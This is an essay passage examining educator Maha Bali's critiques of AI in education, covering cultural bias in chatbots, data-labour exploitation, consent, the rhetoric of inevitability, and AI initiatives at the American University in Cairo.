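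Bali also complains about whose culture counts as normal. Her slides quote a 2023 paper by Atari and colleagues, who found that GPT's answers about values and politics leaned strongly towards Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. In *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models*, Naous and Xu (2025) built a test in Arabic and English from 367 natural sentences with a blank to fill and 58,086 entities, such as personal names, associated with Arab or Western culture. Performance differed more between the two cultures in Arabic than in English, so Arabic speakers may get worse service on their own culture. Scarce data may not be the only cause, because many Arabic names are also ordinary words and Arabic script has no capital letters to mark them as names.

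A small South African study, *Insidious by Design* (2026), looked at subtler patterns in chatbots' answers. Between September 2025 and February 2026, two academics gave ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and Copilot two story openings, each tried with 12 names, and four questions about development, which produced 112 outputs. Characters with Black African names tended to live in townships, with little money and families who had made sacrifices for them. A character with the Afrikaner name Schalk got a bursary and a detailed plan for his engineering degree. When the researchers asked how the developed and underdeveloped worlds differ, no chatbot mentioned Walter Rodney's theory that colonial extraction caused underdevelopment.

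The researchers judged the patterns themselves and didn't report how often each one occurred. They also had only one story for each combination of name, opening and chatbot. Some of the contrast may reflect real inequality in South Africa, where a Black student is more likely than a white student to live in a township. Even so, a chatbot that always puts Black students in townships gives them a narrower range of characters than it gives white students.

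### The "colonizing loudspeaker"

Bali and her co-authors use the metaphor of a "colonizing loudspeaker" for the way AI carries colonial views to millions of people. The metaphor came out of Bali's workshops and the co-authors' conversations, and was inspired by a 2023 work by Owusu-Ansah. Gupta and colleagues explain that colonial views are common in the training data and therefore in the output. Because AI is widely used, these views spread quickly, and people take them for neutral because they come from a machine. Owusu-Ansah feared that this would "drown out the language of missing people".

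The paper doesn't measure any of this. Its four authors, an undergraduate, a doctoral student and two professors, used collaborative autoethnography, in which researchers analyse their own experiences together. They gathered metaphors for AI from research, blogs, Twitter and workshops. Each author then answered seven questions about every metaphor, such as what feelings it evokes, where it helps or harms, and what it shows about equity. They compared their answers and sorted the metaphors by how human they make AI seem and by whether they present it as a useful tool, criticise it or do both. They placed the loudspeaker with the inanimate, critical metaphors, alongside "Western museum" and "fast food". The authors don't claim that their findings generalise.

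The loudspeaker metaphor describes a chatbot's default output better than everything it can produce. A loudspeaker repeats whatever goes into it, whereas a student who knows to ask a chatbot about Rodney will probably get a decent summary. The metaphor also leaves out people who gain a voice through AI. A multilingual student told one of the paper's authors that ChatGPT put him on a par with his white classmates who were native English speakers, and the paper includes "leveling the playing field" as another metaphor.

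On the podcast, Bali responded to the defence that AI only mirrors human prejudice. She said that a person who discriminates can be punished but a machine cannot, and that many people wrongly assume machines are neutral. Her reply is incomplete, because the company that sells the machine or the university that uses it could be held responsible. But it explains why she objects to AI in decisions such as student admissions, where it may be hard to find anyone who will take responsibility for a rejection.

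### Data work in Kenya

To filter out violent or abusive text, a company needs workers to read many examples and label the kind of harm each contains. A program then learns from these labels to catch similar passages. In January 2023 Time magazine reported that workers in Kenya had done this labelling for OpenAI for less than $2 an hour. Their employer, the outsourcing company Sama, said it offered them counselling.

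When Bali spoke to Al Majalla about these workers, she mentioned their low pay and the harm to their mental health. She said the case "disgusted" her and that she stopped using AI for fun because of it. She found it especially troubling that people had suffered in order "to make Chat GPT a more ethical AI".

Low pay and disturbing material are separate harms. Better wages would address the first, but someone would still have to read the passages, so employers would also need to limit exposure and provide proper care. Even if the jobs paid as well as others available locally, that might not justify leaving workers with lasting psychological harm, especially when the client could afford to pay more.

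Bali relies on one investigation of one contractor, covering work done before ChatGPT's release. The investigation is good evidence about how ChatGPT was developed, but not about what data workers in Nairobi earn or endure in 2026. Her later slides mention the "exploitation of labor" only in general terms.

Those slides also extend the point about labour to teachers. They quote Selwyn and colleagues (2025), who argue that AI in education depends on people's hidden work, which creates an "illusion of automation". A teacher who spends an hour correcting an AI-generated lesson plan is doing some of that work. It is far less distressing than reviewing violent text, but claims about the time AI saves often leave it out.

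### Consent, credit and Indigenous data

AI also uses the work of writers and artists, usually without their consent. Bali treats the lack of consent as an ethical issue that students should learn about, and she is also concerned about credit. On the podcast she gave the example of "white supremacy culture", an idea associated with the writer Tema Okun. A chatbot may explain the idea without naming Okun. A student who then cites the chatbot discloses using AI but doesn't credit the source, and also misses Okun's later objections to how people use her work.

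Consent and credit need different solutions, because a company could name its sources but use their work without permission, or pay for a licence and never mention the author.

In her slides, Bali quotes Cardona-Rivera and colleagues (2024) on a dilemma facing Indigenous communities. A community that shares its knowledge so that AI will represent it properly loses control over that knowledge, but if it refuses, Western-centred bias continues. One person's permission may not be enough, because some knowledge belongs to a whole community, which may restrict who can learn it or when. Once a company has trained a model on such knowledge, the knowledge is hard to remove, and the community can't choose who asks about it.

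Sharing may not bring accurate representation. In her slides, Bali also quotes the accessibility researcher Jutta Treviranus, who warns that statistical systems would still decide against small minorities even if the data represented everyone in proportion. If a community of 5,000 people handed over everything it has written, that writing would still be a tiny fraction of the training data. Refusing to share doesn't keep the community out of the model either, since outsiders' accounts of it are already online.

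Egypt is in a far stronger position than such a community because much of its history and literature is already public. When Bali asks for more Arabic and regional material in training data, she is mostly asking companies to use books and archives that their owners could license, rather than knowledge that a community wants to keep to itself. The dilemma matters more for smaller groups within Egypt, such as Nubians or Bedouin communities, whose oral traditions might become training data because someone in Cairo wanted the country to be better represented.

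## Is AI in education inevitable, and who should decide?

People who call AI in education inevitable may mean that AI will continue to exist, that schools and universities must adopt it, or that they must accept the products companies sell. Evidence for one of these claims does little to support the others. Social media isn't going away, for example, but many schools ban phones. ThePrint's *AI dominance is not inevitable. The argument is both misleading and exaggerated* (2026) describes how the rhetoric of inevitability conflates the claims that AI is already here, that it is indispensable, and that people who doubt it only harm themselves.

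### What Bali rejects and what she accepts

Much of what Bali has said against inevitability endorses an argument by Ben Williamson. In her slides dated January 2025, she quotes his view that AI can't be considered "inevitable, beneficial or transformative in any straightforward way". He calls AI in education a public problem that needs public deliberation and continuing oversight. McKinney noted the same three adjectives at Bali's March 2024 talk, so Bali was probably drawing on Williamson there too. In April 2025 the LSE Higher Education Blog reported her view, from a conference on AI in universities, that people should "question the tech inevitability narrative".

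Bali sounded more resigned in the interview with Al Majalla, apparently from 2023. The magazine wrote that she "surrenders to the idea" that AI cannot be stopped, but her own words were conditional. She said that "if we're not going to be able to stop AI", people should at least shape its future to advance their values. She also said that doing nothing didn't seem like an option. She had recently contributed to a paper describing imagined good and bad futures for AI, and said the work forced her to picture a good one after years of seeing mostly harm.

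These statements are compatible, because she can accept that AI will exist and still deny that a university must adopt it or buy what a vendor offers. She doesn't draw the distinction in those terms, though, and she may simply have become less resigned after 2023. A department can also refuse AI without "doing nothing", for example by banning it from its first-year writing course and moving the essays into class.

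In practice, it is harder to separate AI's existence from its adoption. Bali said on the Teaching in Higher Ed podcast in November 2024 that AI was entering everyday tools "against our will for the most part". If a university's email provider adds a chatbot, the university has adopted AI without anyone there deciding to. Staff may be able to switch it off, but refusing AI now takes more effort than accepting it.

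AI adoption can also feel inevitable to people when someone above them has chosen it. Higher Education Strategy Associates' *AI-cademy 2026* (2026) reports that Pakistan's Higher Education Commission told universities to make every student take an AI-related course to graduate. In the United States, the announcement for Oregon State University's panel *AI Refusal* describes academics under growing pressure to adopt AI or justify not doing so, at a university that has partnered with AI companies. A lecturer in either place may have little choice, but identifiable people made the decision and could reverse it, which is a good reason for the public deliberation Williamson calls for.

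Bali has said little about vendors in her own words. On one slide she writes that many companies claiming to do ethical AI have used it to support war crimes "at worst", and more often surveillance and exploitation of labour. She names no company and gives no evidence on the slide. On the podcast she said only that "tech people" see the world differently from educators, rather than knowing something educators don't. According to the description of a later interview, Educating to Be Human's *AI in the Classroom* (2025), she challenges listeners to ask what values the tools contain, but the wording is the podcast's. In these sources she doesn't advise universities on what to demand in a contract, or whether to run a freely downloadable model on their own computers instead. Her case against the vendors' version of AI is therefore less developed than her case against compulsory adoption.

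### Using, refusing and shaming

Bali keeps using AI largely because her job is to advise teachers. She told Teaching in Higher Ed that she doesn't like using AI for literature reviews, but she had to learn six or seven tools when someone asked her for a workshop on it. Teachers also kept asking her department how to detect AI, and hearing that nobody could do it reliably didn't comfort them.

She also opposes "AI shaming", which Sarkar (2025), in *AI Could Have Written This*, defines as attaching negative judgements to the use of AI. Bali thinks people who refuse to use AI shouldn't be shamed either. She writes in a slide on the subject that "we can reject AI despite its potential", just as others can be excited about it despite the ethical problems.

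There is a practical argument, as well as a kind one, for not shaming people who use AI. Gesturing Towards Decolonial Futures' *To the Advocates of AI Shutdown* argues that people who are shamed stop talking about their AI use but don't necessarily stop using it. A student who expects contempt will not admit that a chatbot wrote her introduction, so her teacher can't discuss with her whether that was a good idea. Bali's classroom approach depends on students being open about their use. Downes, a Canadian writer on education technology, quotes a post in which Bali describes letting students judge for themselves where AI helps and asking only for transparency. She reports that they are "becoming better judges of what appropriate use looks like". This is her impression of her own students, and it wouldn't account for those who hid their use.

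Tech Policy Press' *How Shifting Responsibility for AI Harms Undermines Democratic Accountability* adds a political reason. Blaming individual users for AI's energy use, for instance, distracts from regulation and from what companies disclose.

Committed refusers have grounds to be dissatisfied with this even-handedness. In *Refusing Educational Technology*, Shah, He and colleagues (2026) argue that optimism is the default in education, even among people who are seriously critical of technology's effects on inequality, and that few regard refusal as legitimate. If they are right, refusers start at a disadvantage, and a rule that protects users and refusers equally leaves optimism as the default. *Who's Responsible for "Responsible AI"?*, an episode of the podcast Mystery AI Hype Theater 3000 (July 2026), goes further and treats "responsible use" as a new form of AI boosterism. A critic who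 takes that view could say the same of critical AI literacy, since it teaches students to write prompts.

Bali can reply that her model includes deciding not to use AI. BCcampus' *Against Inevitability* similarly describes resistance as something that varies with context and need not be a blanket refusal. Bali's rule also concerns people, so it doesn't stop anyone from attacking a university's decision to buy a product, which is probably the more useful target. But a right to refuse does little to help a lecturer whose contract is up for renewal, and in her slides Bali offers that lecturer more sympathy than protection.

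### If the tools are no longer weak

In November 2024, Bali believed that testing AI hard deflates the hype, but she added that she might soon be wrong. In July 2025, experimental models from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each achieved a gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the leading mathematics contest for school pupils. They solved five of the six problems within the contest's two sessions of four and a half hours each. Models have improved a good deal since.

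Bali's claim is out of date as a general prediction about what people find when they test AI hard. A mathematics student who tests a model that can solve Olympiad problems may well come away more impressed. Those problems are well defined, however, and the same model could still date a mosque to the wrong century.

Some of Bali's teaching advice no longer works with stronger models. She said on the podcast that she had almost never seen a good student paper that was entirely AI-generated, and that teachers who used the tools could easily spot such papers. A lecturer who relies on that now will miss many AI-generated papers. Her department at first tried each assignment on ChatGPT and changed the ones it could do. With strong models, nearly every written assignment needs changing, which leaves in-class work, oral exams and tasks based on students' own experiences. Her complaints about AI inventing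 Egyptian history also become weaker as models answer more accurately.

Greater accuracy wouldn't necessarily remove bias, because a model could identify every mosque in Cairo and still illustrate terrorism mainly with Muslims. The complaints about data workers' pay and authors' consent don't depend on how good the product is. Bali's cake comparison applies more strongly as the tools improve, since few people learn to bake when they can buy excellent cake for almost nothing.

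AI feedback is a harder case. Bali said that if students write with AI and AI comments on the result, then nobody is writing or reading, and perhaps the assignment wasn't necessary. She wants teachers to give human feedback, with smaller classes or more teaching assistants to make that possible. This is easy to defend while AI comments are poor. But if they become as good as a tired lecturer's comments on the 150th essay, a university would be paying for human readers mostly because it matters that a person reads the work. That may be worth the money, but it would be hard to persuade an underfunded public university of that.

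Bali seems to recognize that some objections to AI would remain even if it improved. In her later slides, she asks her audience where AI should not be used in their field, "even if it becomes 'good' at it". People give up more by refusing better tools, so improvement makes adoption more likely and her opposition to inevitability harder to act on. It doesn't make her position false, because people often refuse useful things for good reasons.

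### What she wants instead

Bali told Al Majalla that she wanted her region to build more AI of its own, "for our purposes". She then mentioned Rana El Kaliouby, who led Affectiva, and Nagla Rizk. El Kaliouby is an example of Arab talent, but Affectiva came out of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, so it isn't AI from the Arab world in any strong sense. Rizk's work is closer to what Bali describes. She works at Bali's own university, where she and the research centre A2K4D were managing funding for a feminist AI project.

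Egypt is training more people who could build such tools. Whitehead (2026), in *Egypt Says More Than 100 Faculties Now Offer AI and Computer Science*, reports the government's count of faculties and institutes that teach these subjects. In August 2026 two ministries completed the fourth round of an AI training scheme for universities, which aims to teach skills the labour market needs, according to Egypt Independent's *Ministries of Communication, higher education conclude AI university initiative* (2026). Those needs may be a foreign company's, and a graduate who improves an American chatbot from an office in Cairo adds to local capacity but doesn't serve a local purpose.

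It is also unclear whose purposes "our purposes" would be. Local ownership would bring decisions about AI closer to home, but it would not settle who makes them. The state whose internet providers blocked a privacy company's websites in 2023, for example, might want a national chatbot for reasons that Bali's students would not share.

Her other proposal is for teachers and students to design together. American University in Cairo's *Faculty Develop a Student-Centered Approach to AI Guidelines*, published in October 2026, describes a study that does this, with Bali as co-principal investigator. It covers nine courses, from construction engineering and architecture to the core curriculum. Students in each course first answer a survey on how they use AI and what they think of it. The instructor reads the results alongside those from the wider group and then writes guidelines with the class.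 The researchers then look for what the classes' guidelines have in common. The study runs for four semesters and was then in its second year.

Bali compares AI use to driving, where there are laws, but "if there are no policemen, what are you going to do?" She hopes that students who help write the rules will develop the judgement to act well when no one is watching. This is plausible, though a class could also write lenient rules to suit itself, and a teacher who will later grade the students is not quite an equal partner in writing the rules.

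Students can also reject uses of AI during co-design. American University in Cairo's *Teaching and Research*, a page of guidance for teachers, mentions a co-design session at which students reacted quite negatively to teachers using AI to create syllabuses, generate feedback or design assessments. The page advises against ever using AI to grade, but it sets no specific rules for most other uses by teachers, so they are not bound by the students' dislike of AI feedback.

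For decisions about particular uses, Bali offers a learning and equity matrix. It sorts a practice by whether it improves or harms learning and by whether it is equitable or inequitable, so a practice can do well on one count and badly on the other. She also gives four questions to ask about a new technology:

- Do students learn more with it?
- Does it leave any of them worse off than their classmates?
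- Can teachers or learners use it for something worthwhile, or for something they could hardly have done before?
- What happens to trust and the sense of community in the class?

McKinney reports that a visually impaired student of Bali's used an AI tool that describes pictures, a case that does well on at least the first and third questions. Requiring a whole class to use a tool that only some students could afford would do badly on the second question, even if the tool taught them a great deal.

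Bali tells her audience to fill in their own matrix because the answers depend on context. This is sensible, but it makes the matrix more useful for organising a discussion than for settling one. The four questions also cover only the classroom, and not the workers who labelled the data or the writers whose text went into it, so a tool could pass them all and still depend on the exploitation that she condemns elsewhere. A teacher who shares her wider views would need to add at least one question about how the tool was made.

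### Can the Global South afford pessimism?

Payal Arora, a digital anthropologist at Utrecht University, thinks critics of AI are often well-off people who generalise from their own lives. In D+C's *Why the Global South can't afford tech pessimism*, she calls pessimism "a privilege for those who can afford to despair". Her examples include Afghan women whom the Taliban have shut out of education, and gay people in countries where they can't safely ask anyone whether their feelings are normal. The example closest to Bali's work is a child whose parents can't help with homework or pay for a tutor. Arora concedes that AI makes things up, "but it is better than having no support at all".

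Much of this is compatible with Bali's position. Arora also objects to the concentration of power in a few companies and to the absence of languages and accents from the Global South in the data. She supports local developers such as Sarvam AI in India and Lelapa AI, which specialises in African languages. Bali opposes bans and encourages students to experiment.

Arora and Bali differ mainly in what they compare AI with. Arora compares it with no help, while Bali usually compares it with a teacher who could have done the job. Each comparison suits some students. A first-generation pupil in a crowded school may have nobody to ask at nine in the evening, whereas a student at the American University in Cairo can go to office hours. Arora's comparison becomes risky when a government adopts it, because a ministry that regards a chatbot as better than nothing has less reason to hire teachers. She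 wants people to treat AI's popularity as a reason to reform institutions, but a budget office may treat it as a reason not to. Her examples in the interview also show people's needs more clearly than they show results from AI. Researchers could test whether pupils with no other help learn more when they have an AI tutor.

She warns that governments in India and Europe focus on infrastructure and pay little attention to users, who will go back to commercial tools if the public ones are awkward to use. Her warning is also useful for anyone who shares Bali's hopes for regional AI. An Arabic chatbot that respects the region's history but takes twice as long to answer would probably lose its users too.

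Surveys partly support Arora. International polls generally find more excitement about AI in much of Asia and Latin America, and more nervousness in Europe and North America. A post from Higher Education Strategy Associates describes a similar divide among universities, with many in Asia and Africa hoping to catch up with the West in a single leap, which the post calls "at best a partial truth". It adds that the enthusiasm there is more about other kinds of AI than generative AI, so it may not extend to chatbots in essay courses.

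Neither finding shows what Egyptians think, and people can be excited about a technology and still want a say in it. But the surveys are a problem for Bali. If she attributes the enthusiasm to hype or to an internalised respect for Western products, she starts to sound like the experts she criticises, who think they know what is good for other people. Her commitment to participation requires her to take the enthusiasm at face value and accept that a fair public deliberation in Cairo or Jakarta might choose more AI, and sooner, than she would like.

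### Who speaks, and whether it changes anything

Bali's position at the American University in Cairo (AUC) invites a related objection. Al Bawaba's *AUC Professor Amr El Mougy Explores the Ethics Behind Self-driving Cars* includes the university's description of itself as a "leading English-language, American-accredited institution". Under AUC's guidance, teachers who use AI in a course should make sure every student has the tool, preferably one to which the university subscribes. That is a good rule for a university with subscriptions, but a lecturer with 600 students and no software budget needs different advice and might also rank the problems with AI differently.

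Bali doesn't claim to speak for that lecturer, and she labels the example matrix in her slides with her own context. She also doesn't need to be typical to argue that the people a decision affects should take part in it. The objection is stronger against her list of harms, because losing one's voice in English, for example, may worry her colleagues much more than it worries a teacher who works entirely in Arabic.

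Bali's elite position also gives her an audience. In its *Project overview and documentation*, the American University of Paris lists work done at the American University in Cairo among the inspirations for its own AI initiative. So ideas sometimes travel from South to North, in this case between two American-style universities.

In *At the Tensions of South and North*, Png (2022) doubts that greater representation of the South in AI governance would be enough. Png notes that Europe and North America produce 58% of AI policy and governance frameworks and Africa 1.4%. But under what Png calls the "paradox of participation", organisers can include people in proportion to their numbers while the harms continue and the same institutions keep control of money, agendas and decisions. Those institutions may even benefit, because they can describe the result as inclusive. Png wants people from the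 South to challenge procedures that exclude them, bring expertise on how risks play out locally, and offer other models of governance, such as cooperation between Southern countries.

This suggests testing Bali's proposals by asking whether the participants could have said no and whether that would have changed anything. The guidelines project passes in part, since students help set the rules for their own courses but don't decide which company the university pays.

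The same test applies to the university's new, larger scheme, AI@AUC. صبحى (2026), in *الجامعة الأمريكية بالقاهرة تطلق مبادرة AI@AUC لدمج الذكاء الاصطناعى فى التعليم*, reports that the university launched it in November 2026, aiming for a single vision for integrating AI into teaching, learning, research and administration. Its stated commitments include academic integrity and keeping people in charge of decisions. The university's president, Ahmad Dallal, said that AI was reshaping how people produce knowledge, teach and work, and that the university treats this as an opportunity.

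Parts of the plan resemble critical AI literacy. In فيتو's *عميد دراسات البكالريوس بالجامعة الأمريكية* (2026), Ghada Elshimi, the dean of undergraduate studies, says students should learn from the start how AI works, what sources it relies on and how to check its output, and take courses on its effects on society and jobs. Elshimi doesn't mention there whose knowledge the tools leave out, a question central to Bali's critique. Bali's documented work on AI at the university consists of the guidelines project and her centre's advice to teachers, neither of which is evidence of a role in AI@AUC.

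The initiative takes integrating AI as its starting point, so the university as a whole seems to have already decided to adopt it, though individual teachers may still be free to keep it out of their courses. The students' objection to AI feedback would be a good test of how much participation counts. If the university offers teachers a tool that comments on essays, someone will have to decide whether that objection matters.
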